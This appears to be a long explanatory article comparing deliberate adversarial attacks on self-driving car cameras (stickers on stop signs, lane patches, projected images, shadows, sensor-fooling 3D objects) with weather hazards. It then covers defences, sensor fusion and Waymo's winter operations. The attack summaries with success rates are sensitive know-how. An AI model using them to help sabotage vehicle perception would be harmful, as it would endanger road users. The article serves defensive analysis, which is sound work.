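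Museums have presented the trapping of a self-driving car as a real event. Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001* states, "The car is trapped." The German museum ZKM's *Autonomous Trap 001* describes a vehicle that cannot leave without breaking its own programming, though it lists the work as performance documentation and a print.

In the Vice interview *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, Bridle admits to not having a self-driving car. The car in the picture was a research vehicle for an attempt to build one, and Bridle "wouldn't entirely trust" either the trap or the software. The artwork illustrates an idea but provides no evidence that a ring of salt can stop a car.

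Bridle maintains that the principles are sound, and the federal track tests offer some support. In those tests, one production car stayed in its painted lane and headed for a row of barrels rather than cross a solid line. But that line ran alongside the car, while a ring crosses the car's path a few metres ahead. Software that looks for lines running along the road might ignore the ring or fail to switch on.

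ADOT's brine lines affect far more cars than Bridle's ring could. Bridle ran out of salt while drawing a single circle and had to fetch a few more kilos from the nearest village. A brine lorry treats a whole route in one pass, and every car on that route then drives between the stripes.

Sato and colleagues also tested plain white lines drawn across the lane at a slight angle, which allow a rough comparison with brine stripes. They tried every combination of start and end points on a 20 cm grid and kept the most harmful line for each scene. Lines 12 m long drove the car out of its lane in 2.5% of scenes, and lines 36 m long did so in about 54%. Brine stripes can be much longer, but they run parallel to the lane and nobody has chosen the worst angle for them. The 54% therefore reflects a deliberate search for the most harmful white line, and brine would probably do much less harm on any given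 stretch of road.

### How the two kinds of hazard compare

| | Deliberate attack | Weather, dirt and wear |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody wants perception to fail | Nobody does |
| Worst case | The attacker searches for it | It occurs by chance |
| Frequency | Depends on how many people try | Follows the seasons and road maintenance |
| Area affected | Usually one sign, junction or car | One lens, one road or a whole region |
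| Duration | Until somebody notices and removes it | Minutes for low sun, years for worn paint |
| Reaction to a new defence | The attacker can change the pattern or the target | None |
| Visibility to people | Often looks like graffiti or a road repair | Fog is obvious, a thin salt film is not |

For engineers, the most important difference is that attackers can react to defences and weather cannot. Gilmer and colleagues explain this difference by who moves first. An attacker whose method does not depend on the network produces a fixed range of inputs, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. There is no such fixed range if the attacker studies the finished network first. Fog belongs to the first case because it does not depend on the network. A carmaker can therefore measure an average failure rate in fog and expect it to hold next winter, as long as the cars and roads stay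 much the same. A failure rate averaged over random stickers is of little use for predicting how the network will handle a sticker that somebody chose because it works.

Sato and colleagues showed 100 people the driver's view of their patches. Even for the most noticeable version, fewer than 25% would have taken over before the attack took effect. A driver approaching a disguised patch on a clear day has no reason to slow down, whereas a driver in fog knows that the road is hard to see.

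A storm can affect cars over a wide area at the same time. Suppose a robotaxi company runs 500 cars and 2% of them get into difficulty on a bad day. In a snowstorm, those ten cars may need help within the same hour on ten different roads, and the recovery crews have to drive through the same snow. Spare cars don't help, because their cameras are in the storm too. If the cause is instead a sticker on a sign at one junction, the cars arrive there one after another, and the company can route the rest around it after the first few. A sticker can also affect many cars if a whole fleet runs the same software, but each car still has to pass the sign.

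### Exposure, failure and severity

Risk analysts often compare hazards by their expected harm:

expected harm = exposure × failure probability × severity

Suppose drivers cover 300 million km a year in fog or low sun with steering assistance on. If the software makes one dangerous error per million km, and one error in 50 injures somebody, these errors cause six injuries a year. These numbers are invented, but a regulator could estimate each one from mileage, weather records and tests.

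Suppose somebody alters a stop sign, and 300 cars with driver assistance pass it before a crew replaces it. If the attack works on 6.7% of them, the rate across the combinations Wang and colleagues tested, 20 cars miss the sign. Assuming one injury per 50 errors, as before, each attack causes 0.4 injuries on average, so it would take 15 attacks a year to cause as many injuries as the weather.

The attacker can change every number in this calculation. If the attacker targets a fleet of the one model that the stickers always fool, the failure probability rises to 100%, and a single altered sign causes six injuries, as many as a year of bad weather. The attacker can also increase the exposure by choosing a busier road and the severity by choosing a blind junction. If nobody attacks, the harm is zero. Engineers can measure how a car responds to a sticker, but they cannot use traffic counts to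 predict how many people will put one up, or where.

The US Federal Highway Administration recorded an average of about 1.2 million weather-related crashes a year from 2007 to 2016, or 21% of the national total, with nearly 5,000 deaths a year. Only about 3% of these crashes happened in fog. The figures include every crash in bad weather or on a slippery road, whatever the cause, and nearly all the cars had human drivers. They are therefore good evidence of exposure to bad weather, but they don't measure how often cameras fail. The nine crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation are more relevant to that question.

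The public record seems to contain no confirmed crash caused by a sticker, patch or projected image on a public road. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. Tesla had an interest in giving that answer, and an attack could easily go unrecognised, because investigators might mistake a sticker for graffiti. Still, the absence of known cases is strong evidence that such attacks have been rare so far. It is weaker evidence that they will stay rare, because until recently there were few driverless cars to attack.

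### Attacks that imitate weather, and weather that spoils attacks

Some attacks imitate ordinary hazards. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues cast shadows of chosen shapes on traffic signs and reported misleading a moving camera more than 95% of the time. In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained a network to generate natural-looking images of raindrops that cause misclassification. Tencent Keen Security Lab placed a television in front of a Tesla's windscreen and showed an image that the car's rain detector registered as water, which switched on the wipers. Random black and white speckle had hardly any effect, but a pattern resembling natural textures worked as well as sprinkling water on the glass.

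*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that uses a dotted sticker placed on the camera. The dots look like specks of dirt on a lens and affect everything in the camera's view, without anyone touching a sign. The attacker needs access to the car, though, and washing or inspecting the lens could end the attack.

If a shadow chosen by an attacker can defeat a network, an ordinary one could occasionally do the same. If only one shadow in a million had the wrong shape in the wrong place, a million cars that each passed ten shaded signs a day would meet about ten such shadows daily. An attacker searches for a network's weaknesses, while a large fleet comes across some of them by chance. Attack research can therefore reveal patterns worth looking for in ordinary driving, but it can't show how often they occur.

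Bad weather can also weaken an attack. In fog with an optical range of 50 m, a sticker 25 m away keeps about 22% of its contrast. Snow covers a patch on the road just as it covers lane paint, and reflections on a wet surface can wash out both. Dirt on the lens blurs the fine detail that some attack patterns depend on. Eykholt and colleagues list weather and debris on the camera or sign among the conditions an attack has to survive, but they mainly tested distance and angle.

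However, fog fades the sign as well as the sticker. If mist has already lowered a stop sign's detection score almost to the threshold, even a weak sticker could push it below. The results of Vassilev and colleagues for partly hidden signs in bad weather suggest the same, though an obstruction is cruder than an optimised sticker. The published sticker and patch tests took place mostly in good conditions. Wang and colleagues tested only in sunshine, and Tencent Keen Security Lab limited its favourable verdict on Tesla's lane detection to conditions without strong light, rain, snow or dust. It is therefore still unknown which effect is stronger in real fog.

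### Simpler ways to cause a crash

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a rational attacker would bother with adversarial examples. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and no detector can see a missing sign from any angle or in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so designers have to make cars cope with missing signs anyway.

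Wang and colleagues' results support this argument. Three published methods that took considerable expertise to develop mostly failed on four cars whose networks the researchers couldn't inspect. Putting a bag over the sign would have worked on all of them. Actual sabotage of driverless cars has also been simple. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

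The argument has limits. Human drivers notice a fallen sign and may report it within hours, but they can still read a sign with a few stickers on it, so it could stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that being hard to notice can give an attacker more time and make the act easier to deny, though they found no convincing case in which an attack had to be invisible. Subtlety would matter most to an attacker who wanted to harm automated cars but not other traffic.

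The simple method is also less effective on lanes than on signs. On OpenPilot, the most effective plain white line 12 m long succeeded in 2.5% of scenes, compared with 66% for a calculated patch of the same length. An attacker could still leave a heavy object in the road, which needs no calculation and endangers every approaching vehicle.

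## Whether training against attacks helps in bad weather

The usual defence against calculated patterns is adversarial training, in which engineers attack a network while training it and adjust its weights until it answers correctly despite the attacks. Most of the evidence suggests that this does not also prepare a network for bad weather, so one remedy probably won't cover both kinds of hazard. Adversarial training helps with image noise and some kinds of blur, but it does little for snow or rain and tends to worsen performance in fog.

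### What each kind of training minimises

Adversarial training repeats the attacker's search at every step:

minimise the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here f is the network, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attacker's search. After each search, the training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error the search found.

Weather augmentation adds artificial weather to the training images and has a different goal:

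minimise the average of L(f(T(x, w)), y), with w drawn at random

T(x, w) is the image x with weather w added, such as fog of a certain density. Weather augmentation can change the image as much as real weather does, but it doesn't search for the worst case. It therefore trains a network to do well on average across some large changes, while adversarial training trains it to do well on the worst of many tiny ones.

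A common limit ε is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Suppose fog lets through half the light from a distant car (t = 0.5) and has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the fog equation, a dark pixel of 0.10 becomes 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45, a change of 0.35, or about eleven times the limit. A pale pixel of 0.75 changes only to 0.775, which is within the limit. The difference between the two pixels therefore falls by half, from 0.65 to 0.325. In fog with an optical range of 100 m, the dark pixel's change would stay within the limit only if the surface it shows were less than about 1.5 m from the camera. A network could therefore resist every attack within the limit and still have no protection against this fog.

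The limit doesn't describe stickers well either, because a black sticker on a red sign changes some pixels by far more than 3%. To defend against stickers directly, engineers have to search over patches during training instead.

### Fine detail and broad shading

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) gave the clearest early explanation of the mismatch in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained networks in several ways to classify CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested them on artificially damaged versions. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of damage. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image changes. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included them.

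| Image | Standard training | Adversarial training | Training with random noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Blur as through rough glass | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
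| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |

Adversarial training helped with every type of noise and with three of the five types of blur. It hurt most in fog, where the error rate rose from 10% to 27%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points, so the five-point loss at low contrast may only reflect a weaker network. The loss in fog is too large to explain this way. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) had earlier reported a much greater loss at the most severe low-contrast setting, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

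Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with slow waves carrying the broad shading and fast waves carrying the fine detail. Noise mainly adds fast waves, while fog and low contrast mainly change the slow ones. When the researchers added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, the standard network made many errors with all but the slowest. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors with fast waves and slightly more with the slowest. Training against tiny changes had made it rely less on fine detail and more on broad shading, which fog alters.

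Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad shading, because broad shading carries most of the information in a photograph. The noise also differs from fog because it adds a random pattern without reducing the contrast of what lies behind it.

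Whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on how the results are averaged. It raised average accuracy across all the damage types from 77.3% to 81.0%. But when the researchers divided its error rate for each damage type by the standard network's, the average ratio was 8% worse than the standard network's. Fog strongly affects that average because the error rate in fog nearly tripled.

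This may be one reason why, according to *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024), studies disagree on whether adversarial training helps with ordinary image damage. The best evidence that it helps comes from *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), which set a very small limit on the total change each attack could make to an image during training. The network became robust to changes well beyond that limit, and the method did better overall than training with random noise. But every method the paper compared made performance worse in fog and at low contrast.

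### Road signs in snow and rain

A more recent test comes closer to driving. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise 14 types of traffic sign from 19,610 clear images. They tested it on 3,334 images at each of five strengths of snow and rain. They also trained one version adversarially, with the usual limit of 8/255 and ten search steps per image.

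Other versions trained on weather from a generator, a second network that had learned to add snow or rain to a picture. The most thorough of them combined the two training goals:

minimise the average of [ max L(f(G(x, z)), y) ], with z limited by severity

G is the generator, and z is a set of numbers that controls the weather it generates. The search looks for the snow or rain that is hardest for the network, rather than for tiny pixel changes. Versions that needed less computation used one random sample of weather per image, or the hardest of ten.

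| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest snow | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix, a mixture of general image changes | about 55% | 29.7% |
| One random weather sample | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Hardest of ten weather samples | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Search for the worst weather | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Adversarial training was no substitute for training on weather in this test. In rain, the adversarially trained network did nearly four points worse than one with no special training. In light snow, the choice of training hardly mattered. At the second of the five strengths, the adversarially trained network reached 96.6% and the best weather-trained one 97.2%.

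AugMix did far worse than its reputation suggests, and far worse than the similar AutoAugment did in the fog test. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained it without the special error measure its designers proposed, which may explain part of the gap. But a carmaker can't assume that training on a varied set of image changes will prepare a system for weather that the set doesn't include.

The weather-trained networks had an advantage, because the generator had learned the kind of weather used in the test. Their gains in rain were also small until the researchers trained them on milder rain, possibly because the heaviest artificial rain left too little of a sign to learn from in images only 32 pixels wide. With rain of the second strength in training, the search version reached 70.2% in the heaviest rain, and random sampling reached 66.1%. This gap was statistically significant, so the paper's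 abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes random sampling as comparable without a significant loss. In snow there was no such gap, and random sampling avoids the ten search steps.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that used the same collection of signs, likewise reports that training on generated weather helps only modestly in rain. It attributes this to rain changing the images less than other conditions do. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, by contrast, found rain harder than snow. The benefit of such training evidently depends on the set-up as well as the weather.

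In whole-scene detectors, too, robustness to attacks doesn't seem to go along with robustness to damaged images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 object detectors on general photographs and found no correlation between their scores under attack and their scores on damaged images. This is weak evidence of independence, because each detector's score was its worst result over many kinds of damage. Nearly all the detectors failed completely on a few kinds, including one type of fog, so their scores varied little. The benchmark also tested 76 networks that label every pixel of an image, and found a positive but not strong correlation under one type of attack, while attacks with the 8/255 limit made almost all of them fail. These comparisons are mostly between network designs, so they don't measure what adversarial training would do to any one network.

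### Whether weather training stops attacks

*A-BDD* (2024), which presents a set of driving images with added weather and lighting effects, says that gains in one kind of robustness can transfer to the other. But it notes that no known augmentation helps consistently across different data and conditions.

Training on bad weather probably gives little protection against attacks, because even a million random snowfalls may not include anything like the pattern an attacker would search for.

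*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers trained four types of network on German traffic signs and tested them against attacks using shadows, patches of light and printed stickers. One defence added random blur and noise to the training images. The researchers' own method, LAMDA, links each sign's image to a written description of its shape and colours during training, without using attacks or weather. The table shows accuracy under the shadow attack.

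| Network | Standard training | Training with blur and noise | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 48.8% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 56.7% | 43.7% | 65.9% |
| Swin-T | 71.1% | 58.1% | 74.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 44.8% | 76.3% |

Blur and noise made every network more vulnerable to shadows and stickers, and lowered scores on clean images by two to seven points. Against patches of light, two networks improved by less than two points and the other two got worse. MohajerAnsari and colleagues calculated the attacks on a separate network and used them unchanged on the networks under test, so an attacker who studied the defended network would probably do more harm.

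However, blur and noise differ from weather. A network trained on varied shade and low sun might resist shadow attacks better, because those attacks resemble its training images. Searching for the worst weather, as in the snow and rain test, might also help against an attacker who uses raindrop patterns, but Martínez-Martínez and colleagues do not report testing their weather-trained networks against attacks.

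LAMDA's results also need independent confirmation. Its gains over standard training raise accuracy on clean images from between 96.0% and 99.5% to 99.99% for all four networks. Networks this different would not normally reach the same almost perfect score.

### From simulated weather to real roads

Gains in artificial weather may not carry over to real roads. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Robustness to a new set of ordinary photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial damage and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

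They were careful to separate robustness from general accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy expected from the clean score

One test on a set of real video scored each network on its worst answer among neighbouring frames that look almost identical to a person. Adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 points higher than expected from standard networks with the same accuracy on clean images. For a car, though, accuracy on the worst frames matters more than how far it falls from the clean score. Adversarial training had also lowered the clean scores, so the networks built on the common ResNet-50 design were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than standard training would have made them.

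None of the natural changes in that study was bad weather, so it can't show whether artificial fog prepares a network for real fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) looked at this more directly. They took networks trained to label every pixel in clear street scenes from Cityscapes, a German driving dataset, and compared the networks' scores on artificially damaged scenes with those on ACDC's real bad-weather images.

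| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to collect images in real conditions, which is reasonable for ranking networks in snow but not in fog. In fog, the correlation between artificial and real scores is 0.349, so the artificial scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones. The poor match isn't surprising, because the artificial fog is a cloudy pattern laid over the whole picture without regard to distance. Foggy Cityscapes, an older set, applies the fog equation, which accounts for distance, to each scene and should be closer to real fog.

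These correlations show whether the same networks do well in both tests, but not whether training on artificial snow improves a network's performance in real snow. The best driving evidence on that point comes from Lambertenghi and colleagues, whose Volkswagen could finish its route in low sun or with real raindrops only after retraining on artificially damaged images. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because they made only three runs per condition, all on one street.

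### What the remedies cost on a clear day

Real winter images are the most direct remedy because they include the side effects of weather that artificial overlays leave out, but they are scarce. Mahin and colleagues had only 490 foggy and 496 snowy images from ACDC for testing. Foggy Driving, another real test set, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a network gets 70% of 101 images right, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so a useful five-point gain could easily go undetected.

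In the tests by Taori and colleagues, training on more data was the only measure that improved robustness to several natural changes at once, and it usually didn't lower accuracy on clean images. The gains were small, however. In the best case, a network trained with 300 million extra photographs lost 7.5 points on the fresh photographs, compared with the 8.6 expected from its clean score. A few thousand well-chosen snow scenes might help a car more than millions of extra dry ones, but these results can't confirm that. Confirming it would require training the same driving network with and without the winter images and testing each version in both seasons.

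Training on simulated weather takes much less computation than training against attacks, and it can leave accuracy on clear images almost unchanged. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the available types of image damage, then tested each network on the type left out. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3% to 95.5%. Accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 82.3% to 90.2% when that type was left out, but accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6% when fog was left out. Engineers who want a network to work in fog should therefore include fog in its training, preferably fog that thickens with distance. The extra training happens before the car is sold and doesn't slow the finished network.

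Image restoration leaves the detector alone and cleans up each picture first. To remove fog, software can solve the fog equation for the original brightness:

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

For the dark pixel in the earlier example, this gives (0.45 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.10, the correct value. But the software has to estimate t, and it can get it wrong. If it detects haze on a clear day and sets t to 0.8, a dark car with a pixel value of 0.10 and a shaded pedestrian in front of it at 0.15 both come out below zero. Both turn black, and the pedestrian can no longer be told apart from the car. Restoration is safer if it switches on only when a separate test has found fog.

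Rain removal has a similar weakness because lane edges, poles and cables can look like rain streaks. Even simple filters remove useful detail. MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered accuracy on clean signs by 2.6 to 5.3 points. In tests by Yin and colleagues, a filter that kept only broad shading raised accuracy on blurred images from 72.7% to 89.3%, but lowered it from 96.3% to 92.4% on clean images and from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog. Modern restoration networks are more selective than these filters, but they take time. If restoration and detection must both finish before the next frame arrives 33 milliseconds later, a 20-millisecond restoration step leaves 13 milliseconds for detection.

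Restoration that makes an image look better to a person may not help a detector. Sharpened noise or invented texture can differ from the ordinary images the detector was trained on as much as rain does. A fair test has to count the objects the detector finds before and after restoration, on both real wet roads and dry ones.

Some researchers let the network adapt during use. The car has no labels for the images it meets on the road, so a typical method treats the network's own confident detections as correct and adjusts its weights to match. This can help when the network still finds most objects. But if fog has hidden every grey van, the network may learn that grey vans are background. The car also ends up with weights that its engineers never tested, and it may keep them after the weather clears. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) evaluates this approach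 on two sets of general photographs with 15 types of artificial damage, so success there would not show that adaptation is safe in a real snowstorm.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* explores a more modest form of adaptation, which keeps the network fixed and chooses a different confidence threshold for each type of weather. It aims to keep the expected share of missed objects below a stated limit and to report how many false detections this causes. If a stop sign scores 0.15 in mist, lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 lets the car detect it. The original threshold applies in clear weather, so detection there is unchanged as long as the car identifies the weather correctly. A lower threshold can't help if the fog is so thick that the network proposes no box around the sign, because there is then no score to compare with the threshold.

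## Extra sensors, operating limits and regulation

When a car's cameras cannot detect the road, the car can use another kind of sensor, if it has one, or stay parked until the weather improves. Tesla's cars detect the road ahead with cameras alone, while Waymo's also have radar and lidar.

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla is betting that cameras alone will lower costs and make large robotaxi fleets affordable, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). The saving matters most in cars for private buyers. An extra $1,000 of sensors per car would add $1.5 billion a year to the costs of a company that sells 1.5 million cars annually. A robotaxi operator can spread even $10,000 of sensors over 400,000 km of driving, which adds 2.5 cents per kilometre. These amounts are illustrations, and sensor prices have been falling. In 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced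 a car lidar for under $200. Waymo's sixth generation uses 13 cameras and four lidars per car, down from 29 cameras and five lidars.

Cheap hardware also brings in more data. Millions of Teslas drive on unusual roads every day and can send back recordings for training, whereas Waymo's recalls in 2026 covered fewer than 4,000 vehicles. A fleet of millions will come across far more brine lines and half-erased markings, but more recordings can't restore contrast that fog has removed.

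Tesla also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In August 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that lidar and radar cause "sensor contention", because the car has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. He said Tesla had switched off its radars to increase safety.

The problem is real, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that in mist a camera misses 20% of stationary vehicles and a radar misses 10%, and that their misses are unrelated. The result depends on the rule for combining them:

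missed if either sensor can trigger braking = 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

missed if both sensors must agree = 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%

A car that brakes only when the camera and radar agree misses more obstacles than one with the camera alone. If it brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses very few, but it also reacts to every false detection from both. With one false detection per 1,000 km from the camera and five from the radar, the car would brake for nothing about six times every 1,000 km. Tesla's experience with phantom braking explains why a carmaker would avoid this.

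Removing the radar resolves the disagreement between sensors by always using the camera's reading, even when it is wrong. Software can do better if it estimates how well each sensor works in the current conditions and gives the radar more weight in fog than in sunshine. Musk's argument is therefore strongest against crude ways of combining sensors.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) argues that cameras, radar and lidar complement one another, especially in bad weather. Physics supports this for fog, which barely affects radar. The US investigation of Tesla doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't compare the camera-only cars that crashed with similar cars that have radar.

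### What combined sensors add in bad weather

The cleanest way to measure the benefit of extra sensors is to run the same driving software with and without them, as Liao and colleagues did with RoboDriveVLM. Adding lidar and radar reduced its simulated collision rate by 22% on clean images and 41% in fog, but by only about 19% in snow and in darkness. Their tests used undamaged radar data, which is a fair approximation for fog but an optimistic one for wet snow, because wet snow can stick to a radar's cover.

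In a 2023 comparison of many detectors on nuScenes-C, those that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. In the US Department of Transportation's track tests, cars with radar also did better than cars without it, but the cars came from different makers, so the radar may not explain all of the difference.

How software combines sensors can matter as much as how many there are. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, recorded about 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and infrared sensors. Their network calculates the entropy of each sensor's data, a measure of how much the values vary, and gives less weight to areas with little variation. Although trained only on clear weather, it outperformed single sensors and simpler combinations in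 real fog and snow. The method suits fog because a uniform grey patch has low entropy. It suits rain less well, since streaks and false lidar points add variation but no information.

A combined system can also become dependent on one of its sensors. Many early designs used lidar points to decide where in the camera image to look, so they failed when the lidar did, even if the cameras still worked. *BEVFusion: A Simple and Robust LiDAR-Camera Fusion Framework* (2022) processes the data from each sensor separately before combining them. When its training included simulated lidar faults, it scored 15.7 to 28.9 points higher than the best earlier methods in tests with such faults.

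### When all the sensors degrade together

Extra sensors help most when they fail at different times, but a storm tends to make them fail together. In the Ingolstadt hall tests, the radar could make up for the camera and the lidar in fog, but heavy rain degraded both the lidar and the radar.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of vehicles in ordinary weather and 80% in a rare snowstorm that coats both, and that such storms account for 1% of driving. Each sensor then misses about 1.8% of vehicles overall. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss the same vehicle in 0.018 × 0.018, or about 0.03% of cases. The true figure is

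0.01 × 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.65%

This is about 20 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the snowstorm. Multiplying the two average failure rates would badly overestimate the safety of the pair.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why separate heaters and washers can help as much as another sensor. If cleaning keeps the radar's miss rate in the storm down to 10%, the combined miss rate falls from 0.65% to 0.09%. Replacing cameras with lidar does not solve the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues' lidar system failed in simulated fog and rain.

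### Attacks that a second sensor can stop

A second type of sensor makes it harder to fake an object or hide one. A picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road has no height, so lidar records only flat asphalt. If a printed pattern stops a camera network from recognising a lorry, radar can still detect the lorry.

A second sensor helps only if the car's software lets it overrule the first. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X, which still had radar at the time, and the car slowed down. Braking for a pedestrian that only one sensor detects is sensible, because radar detects people less reliably than it detects cars, but it also makes the car vulnerable to fake pedestrians.

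Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, used printed patterns to attack only the camera in six detectors that combine cameras with lidar. The patterns compromised all six and, in one test, reduced mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. The attack worked even though the lidar data were intact, because the networks had learned to rely on both inputs. An attacker can also target both sensors at once. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed and 3D-printed odd-shaped objects that neither sensor's network recognised. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, though it takes considerable skill.

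A second sensor, such as radar or lidar, helps least with lane markings and the text on signs. Radar can't read a stop sign, and lidar measures the sign's shape and position but usually not its wording. A false lane line is as flat as a real one, so lidar can't tell them apart by shape. Lidar can also measure how strongly paint reflects its laser, but a misplaced stripe of white paint reflects as well as a correctly placed one.

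A detailed stored map is the better defence here, because the software can detect that a stop sign has vanished or that a new line crosses the lane. The same check works on brine lines and worn paint. But roads change, and a car that relies too heavily on its map will miss a lane closure that began that morning.

### How operating limits work

When the sensors and the map can't make up for the conditions, the operator has to restrict where and when the car drives. Forecasts provide the earliest signal. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. A citywide warning can keep cars off streets that stay dry, and a sudden downpour can arrive without a warning.

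Measurements from the cars are more local. Each Waymo vehicle measures the weather around it and shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in that city. Waymo's software also distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when grip is low.

The stopping-distance formula shows that a car travelling at 40 km/h, with a one-second reaction time, needs about 20 m to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 43 m on packed snow (0.2). To stop within 20 m on snow, it has to slow to about 25 km/h. That speed is practical on a city street but not on a motorway, where other drivers may be going four times as fast.

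The last step is to withdraw the cars before the roads become unsafe. If passengers need up to 20 minutes to finish their trips and the empty cars need another 30 to reach a depot, the operator has to decide at least 50 minutes ahead. Jeffrey Tumlin, a former head of San Francisco's transport agency, has also suggested limiting fleet size, telling CNBC that regulators should ask how many driverless cars are reasonable for a given time, place and weather. With a smaller fleet, the operator would have fewer cars to rescue in a storm.

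European rules include weather limits in a driverless system's approved operating domain, and the vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of that domain, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. This works well for conditions that a car can measure, such as visibility, but less well for a salt film that its software doesn't detect.

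### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo prepared for snow by driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. By October 2025 it had covered tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, less than a thousandth of its 100 million driverless miles. It also uses simulation and closed tracks, where the car can slide on ice without endangering anyone.

Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, is a van with heated sensors and other equipment for snow and ice (Axios, 2026). An automated system cleans the sensors so that the vehicle doesn't have to pull over. Waymo has published no figures on how well this system removes a salt crust.

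Denver offered little practice with snow during the first winter of tests. Metzger (2026), who described an August preview ride before the public launch in *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis*, had reported in an earlier article that the city was having its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. According to Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo responded that the entire fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns, including in Minneapolis snowstorms. That is plausible for falling snow, but local practices such as ploughing patterns and brine spraying are harder to learn elsewhere.

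Announcements about winter testing can give the impression that driverless taxis already carry passengers through snow. The three places with the clearest recent reports are at different stages:

| Place | Stage in autumn 2026 | Person at the wheel | Public rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Public service since September, with snow driving still under test in late November | No, in public service | Yes |
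| Detroit | Driverless tests since October | No | No |
| Fairbanks, Alaska | Winter tests since November | Yes | No |

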